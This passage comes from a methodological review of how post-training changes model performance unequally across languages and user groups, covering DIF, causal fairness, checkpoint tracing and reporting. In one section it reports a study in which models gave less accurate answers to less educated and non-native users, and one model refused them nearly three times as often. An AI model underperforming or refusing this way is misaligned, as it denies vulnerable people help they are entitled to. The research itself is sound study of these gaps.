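In Li and colleagues' study, rewarding only correctness moved nearly all the reasoning back into English. Raj and colleagues' released model also drifted to English under rewards that ignored language, and the two results together make this pattern more credible than either would alone. But the two groups define failure differently. Li and colleagues require the visible reasoning to be in the user's language, while Raj and colleagues required the sibling of their released model to use that language only in the final answer. Some attempts that Li and colleagues count as failures would therefore satisfy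 a user who skips the reasoning.

The study started from a released model that had already gone through post-training, so it did not measure how that earlier training changed the base model. The two kinds of reinforcement learning also ran for different numbers of steps. Because the study used only 70 problems, its results may not carry over to easier mathematics.

#### How many languages the training covers

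Most of these studies compare models that differ in many ways at once. Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) controlled the training themselves in *English is Not All You Need*. They fine-tuned five base models on 22 mixtures of languages for each of two tasks, for a total of 220 runs. The tasks were school mathematics and API calling, in which the model turns a request into a command for another program. The examples were translations of one another, and each language in a mixture contributed the same number of examples.

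The table shows the median change in accuracy from adding one more language to English-only training.

| Language of the test | API calling | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| The added language | +9.3 points | +8.4 points |
| Another language, absent from training | +3.4 | +1.6 |
| English | +0.9 | +3.4 |

The gap between English and the added language narrowed, typically without any loss for English speakers. With up to ten languages in training, low-resource languages such as Swahili and Bengali kept improving, while high-resource ones levelled off. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was an exception, as its accuracy on API calling dipped once the mixture grew beyond four or five languages.

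Models performed better in English when training included a second language in 75% of the 40 comparisons, with an interval from 60% to 86%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the comparisons share only ten English-only runs, so one unusually poor run affects four comparisons. Adding a language also doubled the number of training examples. The new examples were translations of existing problems, but they still gave the model more practice, so the improvement could come from either the second language or the additional practice. Either explanation would justify including more languages, but the two have different implications for a developer with a fixed budget.

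Dhaliwal and colleagues tested mathematics with MGSM, in which Peter and colleagues found translation errors. All the runs used the same faulty items, so the errors matter less for comparing training mixtures than for comparing languages at one checkpoint.

#### The languages that lose most depend on the scale

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested base and post-trained versions of models from six families on grammar in 101 languages, which they grouped by how much web text exists in each. Each test item is a pair of sentences that differ in one word form, such as a verb that does or doesn't agree with its subject. A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

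Scores fell in every group, and Chen and Jumelet conclude that languages with few resources pay the highest price. Their averages for the largest model in each family support this on only one of three scales:

| Text available | Languages | Before | After | Loss in points | Loss in logits | Share of the score above chance that was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% | 2.8 | 0.12 | 18% |
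| Medium | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% | 4.2 | 0.28 | 13% |
| High | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% | 3.9 | 0.54 | 9% |
| Highest | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% | 3.3 | 0.97 | 7% |

The languages with the least text lost the least when the loss was measured in points or logits, and the most only when it was measured as a share of the model's accuracy above chance. Measuring the loss as a share is reasonable, because a model that is already guessing in a language has nothing left to lose. But evaluators should choose this scale deliberately and name it in their conclusion.

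Part of the loss may also come from the format. Chen and Jumelet gave the base models plain text and the post-trained models the same sentences inside a chat template. The average score fell by 3.5 points when measured this way, but by only 0.5 when they asked the models directly which sentence was correct. Scores on the direct question were much lower at both checkpoints, so it isn't necessarily the better test. The pairs also differ between languages, because the benchmark's creators built them from texts in each language separately. A stable difference in difficulty between languages, like the DIF that Dhar and colleagues found between translations, would cancel out if the change between checkpoints were measured in logits, but not if it were measured in points.

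#### Why the results for languages disagree

The results conflict for at least three reasons, one of which is the training data. Scores in other languages improved most reliably where training included those languages, and fell most sharply where the rewards did not depend on the language of the answer.

Results also depend on the kind of answer required. Ryan et al. and Raj et al. both found broad gains when models only had to choose an option, and some losses when they had to write the answer out. But written answers improved on XorQA and in translation, so this isn't a general rule.

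Finally, the studies use different starting points. Dhaliwal and colleagues began with base models that had little practice at the task, so almost any training helped, while Li and colleagues used an already refined model that had much more room to get worse. An evaluator asking whether post-training helps Swahili speakers has to specify the training stage, the data and the starting checkpoint.

### Communities and demographic subgroups

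The evidence on other traits is thinner, and much of it isn't about capability. Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Lived Experience*, fine-tuned three small instruction-tuned models on 3,118 posts from mental-health forums on Reddit. The target answers had to resemble the advice members gave in the comments. The score was the share of a reply's suggestions that closely matched advice on similar posts from the same group of forums. The table shows the relative change in this score after supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning.

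| Group of forums | Gemma | Qwen | MediPhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma and abuse | +103% | +20% | +20% |
| Psychosis and anxiety | +77% | +64% | +20% |
| Compulsive disorders | +11% | +398% | −17% |
| Coping and therapy | +43% | +99% | +10% |
| Mood disorders | +44% | +51% | −8% |

The score can't exceed 1, so a gain of 398% means Qwen started at 0.20 or below on those forums. If it ended at its overall average of 0.48, it started at about 0.10 and rose by 0.38. A group that started higher could rise by the same amount but show a much smaller percentage gain. Readers need each group's scores before and after training to compare the changes properly.

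No group gained most in all three models. The compulsive-disorder forums had the largest relative gain in Qwen and the smallest in the other two. The differences between groups may therefore come partly from the particular models or from chance, since the five groups have only 668 test posts in total. Chandra and colleagues tested whether each model's overall gain was significant, which doesn't show that the groups gained unequally.

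The score may also behave differently across forums, because a forum with more posts offers more advice to match against, which can make a match easier. Chandra and colleagues note that matching what a forum tends to recommend isn't the same as giving good advice, and they warn against treating their results as evidence that a model is safe or effective for peer support.

#### Two measures of disparity, two answers

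*Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu et al., 2026) studied 98 demographic subgroups in Singapore. A model had to take on a persona, such as a Chinese Buddhist, and predict that subgroup's most common answer to a World Values Survey question. The researchers fine-tuned seven open models on 50 subgroups and tested them on the other 48. Average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 62.4%.

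Tan and colleagues report that fine-tuning narrowed the disparity between subgroups in accuracy but widened the disparity in error size (as a fraction of the answer scale). They measure disparity as the gap between the highest and lowest subgroup values, divided by the highest. Averaged over the models, disparity fell from 0.240 to 0.179 for accuracy and rose by 0.056 for error size.

The division matters a lot. The next table uses their results for 13 subgroups defined by age and ethnicity, averaged over the seven models.

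| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, lowest and highest subgroup | 38.1%, 48.9% | 55.2%, 67.7% |
| Gap in accuracy | 10.8 points | 12.5 points |
| Gap divided by the highest accuracy | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Average error, lowest and highest subgroup | 0.232, 0.313 | 0.145, 0.215 |
| Gap in average error | 0.081 | 0.070 |
| Gap divided by the highest error | 0.26 | 0.33 |

In absolute terms, the gap in accuracy between these subgroups grew and the gap in error size shrank, the reverse of both relative results. The relative gap in error size can grow even when the subgroups move closer together, because the number it is divided by shrinks when all the errors shrink. For eight subgroups defined by ethnicity and religion, the gap in accuracy narrowed on both scales, while the gap in error size again shrank in absolute terms and grew in relative terms.

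Accuracy gains differed only modestly between individual subgroups. Accuracy rose by 15.5 points for Malays aged 55 to 64 and by 19.2 points for Chinese people aged 25 to 34, a difference of 3.7 points, or about eight of the 214 questions.

The answer key may also be less reliable for small subgroups, some of which had only about 40 respondents. Tan and colleagues checked that the most common answer's lead didn't depend on a subgroup's size, but the same lead is less certain among 40 people than among 300. An unreliable key limits how accurate a model can appear, and it can reduce the measured gain for small subgroups.

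The task measures how well a model predicts a group's opinions, so it doesn't show whether older Malay users get worse help from the model.

### Less educated and less proficient users

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, measured the quality of the help that models gave users. They gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions from two tests, one with 817 questions about common misconceptions and the other with 1,000 about science. They placed a short biography of the user before each question, varying the user's education, command of English and country of origin.

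On the questions about misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when there was no biography. The effects on the science questions were smaller, and for GPT-4 they weren't significant. Accuracy dropped most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. Claude refused to answer these users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography.

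The study tested only finished models, so its results can't show that post-training caused the gap. In the notation for the unequal change, it measured F₁ − R₁ but not F₀ or R₀. The models might have learned from pretraining text that people who describe themselves this way tend to receive or give worse answers. Post-training might then have widened the gap, left it unchanged or narrowed it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest, as a possible cause, that human raters rewarded answers that confirmed the raters' own mistaken beliefs.

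The biographies are another limitation, because few people introduce themselves before asking a science question. A language model also wrote most of the biographies and may have exaggerated the traits. Weeber and colleagues later compared cues and found that stated traits produced far more differences between groups than real conversations did.

Later work supports the finding on language proficiency with more natural prompts. In a different 2026 paper also called *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens made 190,911 variants of real requests for writing help by varying their fluency. They tested 34 open models and found that response quality differed substantially between the least and most fluent prompts. The models' answers mirrored the prompt's vocabulary and organisation, but not its spelling mistakes.

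That result comes from comparing prompts rather than checkpoints, so it also doesn't show what role post-training plays. Mirroring could come from pretraining, in which a model learns to continue a text in the same style. Kou and colleagues found that post-training weakened one kind of mirroring, the use of the user's dialect features. If it also weakened the mirroring of vocabulary and organisation, post-training might even narrow this gap.

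An evaluator could test this on Llama 3 8B, whose base version is public, by giving the base and post-trained versions the same questions with and without the biographies, in a format the base model can handle. The evaluator would score refusals separately, because a base model that never learned to refuse would otherwise look fairer just for answering everyone.

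## Tracing the cause of an unequal change and reporting it

An unequal change can come from the grading, the test items or the model, and each needs a different fix. The table lists six causes in the order an evaluator should check them. Scoring faults and unusable answers come first because an evaluator can usually find them from the saved answers alone. Leaked test items come before narrower abilities because leaks distort any score used for matching.

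| Cause | Sign in the data | Test that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring fault | One group has more correct answers marked wrong | Regrade a blind sample from both groups and both checkpoints |
| Unusable answers | Refusals, cut-off answers or replies in the wrong language rise in one group | Split the score into usable answers and accuracy, then rerun with a higher limit or an explicit language instruction |
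| Faulty form | A few items fail in one form, often with the right answer to a different question | Have a new person solve each form, repair the faults and rerun both checkpoints |
| Leaked items | One group's score jumps on published items only | Search the training data and test newly written items of the same kind |
| Narrower ability than the one matched on | DIF flags cluster in one skill | Match on that skill's score, and compare the groups' changes skill by skill |
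| Real change in capability | The loss is spread over many items and survives the other checks | Repeat the comparison on new items and on users' own tasks |

Several causes can act together, so the evaluator should recalculate the unequal change after each check. Suppose it starts at −12 points and regrading brings it to −9. Replies in the wrong language account for 4 of those 9 points, faulty translations for 1 and leaked items for 2. That leaves 2 points that may be a real loss of skill. The report should still include the 4 points from replies in the wrong language, because the users can't read those replies.

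Results on other benchmarks can help narrow down the cause of an unequal change. When their model got worse at finding answers in Indian-language passages, Raj and colleagues listed the properties of each benchmark, such as the language of the question and whether the answer had to come from a supplied text. The model had improved at summarisation, which also supplies a text, so the loss seemed to require both an Indian language and an answer taken from a passage. The model also improved on XorQA, which would count against this explanation if XorQA supplies a passage, but the researchers hadn't confirmed whether it does.

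### Why expert review often settles little

When a DIF test flags an item, the usual next step is to ask experts what is wrong with it. The experts often can't say, and Maeda and Lu (2025) help to explain why in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*. They had DIF results for 42,180 items from American school tests of English and mathematics, covering eight pairs of groups. They trained a language model to predict each item's DIF from its text, then estimated how much each word contributed to the prediction.

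The text explained between 4% and 32% of the variation in DIF, depending on the pair of groups. The lowest figure, for Native American and White students, is uninformative because the typical standard error (0.47) was larger than the spread of the DIF values (0.40), so there may have been almost no real DIF to predict. The highest figure was for girls and boys. Chance accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in that comparison, so the text still left more than half of the real DIF unexplained.

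Words such as "narrator", "summarize" and "feelings" were associated with items that favoured girls over boys with the same overall score, and "decay", "rounded" and "nearest" with items that favoured boys. Most of these words belong to topics that the tests cover by design. Maeda and Lu suggest that girls may be better at writing (the narrower ability in the table above) than boys with the same total score. If that explains the difference, an expert who checks a writing item for confusing phrases won't find the cause.

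Other influential words, such as "a" and "two", looked like noise. When the researchers retrained the model with a different random seed, the words' contributions correlated at only 0.60 with the earlier ones. Even a stable association may not be causal; for example, deleting "read the following story" from an item won't help if one group is better at reading stories.

The items' writers had followed fairness guidelines, so obvious faults were probably rare. Reviewers may find more of them in a machine-translated benchmark.

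### Causal accounts of item fairness

A DIF flag is a statistical association, so it doesn't show what would remove the difference. *Rethinking Item Fairness Using Single World Intervention Graphs* defines causal DIF by comparing a hypothetical world in which people belong to one group with another in which they belong to a different group. This comparison is hard to interpret for traits such as gender, because nobody can assign them. In *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, Suk and Lyu (2026) instead split group membership into parts that someone could change.

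One of their examples is an algebra question from a 2019 New York exam. To solve it, students had to know that a bicycle has two wheels and a tricycle three. Being an English learner can affect the answer in two ways:

- The student may not know the words. This is irrelevant to algebra, and a short lesson on "bi-" and "tri-" before the test could change it.
- The student may have learned less algebra from lessons taught in English. This affects the ability that the exam is meant to measure, and teaching in the student's first language could change it.

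Let v stand for knowledge of the words and c for understanding of the lessons. Y(v, c) is the answer a student would give under those conditions, and θ(c) is the algebra ability the student would have. The item is unfair in Suk and Lyu's sense if, for students with the same θ(c),

P(Y(1, c) = 1) ≠ P(Y(0, c) = 1)

Changing only the vocabulary changes the chance of success. In the other example, a 1980s SAT question about basketball, the part to change is familiarity with the sport rather than gender.

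Naming a cause for a flagged difference adds a proposed remedy and the conditions it depends on, but by itself adds no evidence. Suk and Lyu assume that in the observed data every English learner has low vocabulary and every other student has high vocabulary, so the effects of English-learner status and vocabulary can't be separated statistically. Their estimate is the difference between the groups at equal ability, adjusted for background factors such as income and immigration status. Attributing it to vocabulary requires that no other group difference irrelevant to the ability being tested affects the answer. That assumption can fail, and *On the Complex Sources of Differential Item Functioning* (2025) notes that one item can show DIF on several background variables.

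With language models, an evaluator can run the experiment that Suk and Lyu only imagine. Suppose the later checkpoint seems to misread a dialect phrase. The evaluator gives both checkpoints the same dialect items with and without a short explanation of the phrase:

| Dialect items | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the explanation | 60% | 48% | −12 points |
| With the explanation | 61% | 59% | −2 points |

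Explaining the phrase removes 10 of the 12 points, which is much stronger evidence than an expert's opinion that the phrase looks difficult. Extra text can shift scores for other reasons, so the evaluator should also test an explanation of an irrelevant word, and add both explanations to the standard forms.

### Finding the responsible stage

If the loss survives the checks on grading and items, the next step is to score every saved checkpoint on the same items. In this invented example, the last column gives each stage's own unequal change:

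| Checkpoint | Reference | Focal | Gap | Unequal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 36% | −4 | |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 62% | 50% | −12 | −8 |
| After preference tuning | 64% | 51% | −13 | −1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 70% | 60% | −10 | +3 |

The changes at each stage add up to the total of −6 points because each stage starts with the gap that the previous one left. Comparing only the base and final models would hide the 8 points lost during fine-tuning. But neighbouring stages share a checkpoint, so a focal score that was low by chance after fine-tuning would make fine-tuning look worse and preference tuning look better by the same amount.

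A later stage can also repair a fault that an earlier one caused. According to *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, supervised fine-tuning left the models prone to endless repetition, and the developers added a separate stage to correct this. In Li and colleagues' models, reinforcement learning corrected the loops that fine-tuning had caused.

Scores from each training stage help trace an unequal change only if the tests cover both groups. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) gives a small model's scores in English and Russian before and after preference tuning. On the MMLU exam, the model gained 0.2 points in English and nothing in Russian. Its largest gain, 15.5 points, was on IFEval, an English test of instruction following. The results include no equivalent test in Russian, so they don't show whether Russian speakers had a similar gain.

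### Changing one ingredient at a time

Each training stage combines data, rewards and settings, so a developer who knows which stage introduced an unequal change still has to find the cause within it. This requires retraining from the same starting checkpoint, changing one ingredient and keeping the rest the same. *Tower+* (2025) applies this method to whole stages of a translation model's training, for example by comparing versions with and without the final reinforcement learning.

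Raj and colleagues' sibling model changed tasks and rewards together, and separating the two would take four models. Suppose their unequal changes, in points, are:

| | Original reward | Reward that also checks the reply's language |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | −20 | −12 |
| Added tasks in the focal language | −9 | −2 |

A developer who trained only the models that scored −20 and −2 would know that the package removed 18 points of inequality, but not whether the tasks caused the whole reduction, the reward did, or neither helped without the other. With all four models, the developer can see that the tasks contribute 10 or 11 points and the reward 7 or 8. Raj and colleagues say the most useful next experiment is to separate the added tasks from the reward terms.

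A comparison between imperfectly matched training runs can still show what caused a large effect. Li and colleagues trained models with and without a language reward, and the models differed by 91 points in how often they reasoned in the requested language. The language-reward run had two phases, and the later one also used half the response limit and twice the batch size, so the researchers describe their comparisons as diagnostic rather than fully matched. They argue convincingly that the other settings couldn't produce a gap that large, though the same argument wouldn't work for a gap of 3 points.

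The language reward needed a second phase because, in the first, a wrong answer could earn credit for being in the right language. In their training records, such answers accounted for between 44% and 82% of all the reward in that phase. In the second phase, only correct answers could earn the language credit.

Adding data for one group creates another matching problem, because either the total amount of training rises or the other group's share falls. *Double Trouble* (2026), a study of pretraining in two languages, compares bilingual and English-only models twice, once with equal amounts of English training and once with equal total training. The effect it studied was larger than the variation between random seeds in both comparisons. The same two controls would help interpret Dhaliwal and colleagues' result, because adding a language in that study also doubled the number of examples.

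Equal numbers of prompts don't guarantee equal training either. Some reinforcement learning methods discard a prompt when every attempt at it earns the same reward. Suppose 70% of the prompts are in English and 30% in Swahili, and the attempts earn different rewards on half of the English prompts but only a tenth of the Swahili ones. Swahili's share of the prompts that the model learns from is then

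(0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.50) = 8%

Raj and colleagues used such a method but couldn't reconstruct the real mixture, because their logs didn't identify the discarded prompts. Developers should record which prompts are discarded. They can also use logs to help choose which ingredient to vary. In the same project, when attempts at the same prompt were in different scripts, those in the Latin script earned 0.168 more reward on average. Those answers may also have differed in correctness or length, so an experiment would be needed to tell whether the script caused the difference.

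The starting checkpoint also matters, including the one used for the reward model in preference tuning. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) trained reward models from two base models, Llama and Gemma, on the same preference data. The Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models ranked words about agency and communion (roughly, achievement and getting along with others) differently. More preference data reduced the difference, but the source of the data had little effect. Replacing the reward model's base may therefore change what preference tuning rewards, even if the data stays the same.

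### Decision rules

A developer should decide what counts as an acceptable result before seeing the scores. A no-harm margin limits how much any group's score may fall, and a gap limit restricts how far one group may fall behind another. Both are needed, because a gap limit alone would allow two groups to lose 10 points each.

Each rule has three possible outcomes. The checkpoint passes if the whole confidence interval is on the acceptable side of the limit, fails if the whole interval is on the other side, and is undecided otherwise. Suppose a developer sets a no-harm margin of −2 points and a gap limit of 3. After post-training, the reference group has gained 6 points and the focal group 2:

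| Rule | Limit | Estimate | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm to the focal group | A loss of no more than 2 points | Gain of 2 | −1 to 5 | Pass |
| Growth of the gap | No more than 3 points | 4 | 0 to 8 | Undecided |

The focal group may have lost a point, but a loss of more than 2 points is implausible. The gap probably grew by more than the 3-point limit, although the data are also compatible with growth of 1 or 2 points. If the estimate stayed at 4, the interval would have to be a quarter as wide to exclude 3, which would take about 16 times as many items of the same kind. Matched forms and repeated answers could reduce that number. The developer should decide in advance how to respond to an inconclusive result, for example by keeping the earlier checkpoint available to the focal group.

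The margins depend on how much losing a correct answer harms the users. If accuracy drops by 2 points, a group that starts at 80% loses one in 40 of its correct answers, while a group that starts at 10% loses one in five.

A nonsignificant difference doesn't support a claim that the groups benefited equally. If the unequal change is −4 points with an interval from −9 to 1, the focal group's change could still be 9 points worse than the other group's. A developer who wants to claim equal benefit can use an equivalence test. The developer chooses a margin, such as 3 points either way, and claims equivalence only if the data rule out larger differences in both directions. At the usual 5% level, the 90% interval has to lie entirely within the margin.

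With the error rates used earlier for 500 items per group, an equivalence test with a 3-point margin needs about 3,600 items per group for an 80% chance of success, even if the groups truly changed equally. A smaller test will usually fail to establish equivalence, which is the right result when there is too little evidence.

A developer can claim that no group was harmed only if every group passes its test. These tests need no correction for the number of groups, since one failure blocks the claim, but they do need precise estimates. If ten groups each have an independent 90% chance of passing, all ten will pass only 35% of the time. Searching many groups for DIF does need a correction. In *Beg to DIFfer*, An and Kim (2025) set a stricter threshold for intersecting groups, such as combinations of gender and ethnicity, by simulating data from a fitted model.

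### A reporting template

The example entries continue the same invented case:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints and stages between them | Base model and final model, with file identifiers; all of post-training |
| Groups and how the test represents them | 1,000 items from standard speakers and 800 from dialect speakers |
| Scores before and after | Reference 70% and 76%; focal 58% and 60% |
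| Each group's change, with 95% intervals | Reference +6 points (3 to 9); focal +2 (−1 to 5) |
| Unequal change, in points and logits | −4 points (−8 to 0); −0.22 logits |
| Usable answers before and after | Reference 97% and 97%; focal 97% and 95% |
| Prompts, limits and graders | Same settings for both groups; results with and without worked examples |
| DIF method, anchors and result | 40 anchors chosen by speakers; DIF changed on six items; −3.4 points without them |
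| Number of tests and correction | One planned comparison; 12 exploratory ones, labelled as such |
| Causes checked | Grading, usable answers, forms and leaks; no newly written items yet |
| Training runs | One, so the result describes this checkpoint rather than the training method |
| Decision rules, set in advance | No-harm margin passed; gap limit undecided |
| Item-level data | Where to find it, and which items remain private |

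The DIF entry gives the effect of the flagged items in points because their number alone doesn't show whether they matter. *A Simple Approach for Differential Test Functioning Based on Sum Scores* (2026) likewise notes that the size of a whole test's differential functioning is often easiest to interpret on the raw-score scale.

### Releasing item-level data

Other researchers can check most of these entries only if they have the individual responses. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishing them should be the norm. To show that this is feasible, the paper presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each record stores the original item separately from the prompt the model received, along with the model's settings, its response and the score.

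In one analysis, the researchers grouped the items in a test of simple deduction by how models' results varied on them. Each item asks which animal a character is afraid of, and the groups largely matched the correct answers, such as "wolf" or "sheep". The scores therefore partly reflected which animals a model tended to name, rather than its ability to deduce, and averaging across items can hide this.

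To study unequal changes, researchers would also need each record to identify the checkpoint, the user group and the other forms of the same problem. They could then pair the answers, try different anchors and recalculate the result on another scale.

Publishing test items makes them more likely to end up in training data. According to the paper, developers can also use published items to filter that data. It suggests holding some items back, limiting access to verified researchers, or delaying publication. Holding items back seems especially important for comparing groups, because English forms may spread more widely than translations. The evaluator should keep some problems private in every form.

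Another objection is that publishing the responses takes extra work. The responses already exist after an evaluation, so most of the work is converting and checking them, although maintaining a shared archive takes ongoing effort. Data from real users need more care, and where prompts could identify people, the evaluator can publish the scores and random user codes without the text.

### What developers report

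Some developers already publish results by language. In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, OpenAI reported a narrower gap between English and a sample of underrepresented languages (Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba). Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was its first to assess the gap in accuracy between English and several low-resource languages.

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Multilingual support* now covers Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. It gives each model's Global MMLU score in a language as a percentage of its English score. In an earlier version, which used professional translations of MMLU, Anthropic reported relative scores for five models that ranged from 80.1% to 96.7% in Hindi and from 46.1% to 78.9% in Yoruba. Users can see that the choice of model matters much more in Yoruba than in Hindi.

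However, relative scores can hide a growing gap. If a model's English score rises from 80% to 90% and its Yoruba score from 60% to 67.5%, the relative score stays at 75% while the gap grows from 20 to 22.5 points. A breakdown by language also doesn't show differences between speakers of the same language, such as dialect or education. A developer who already runs these tests could show how much of each gap came from post-training by also running them on the checkpoint from before that training and publishing both sets of raw scores.
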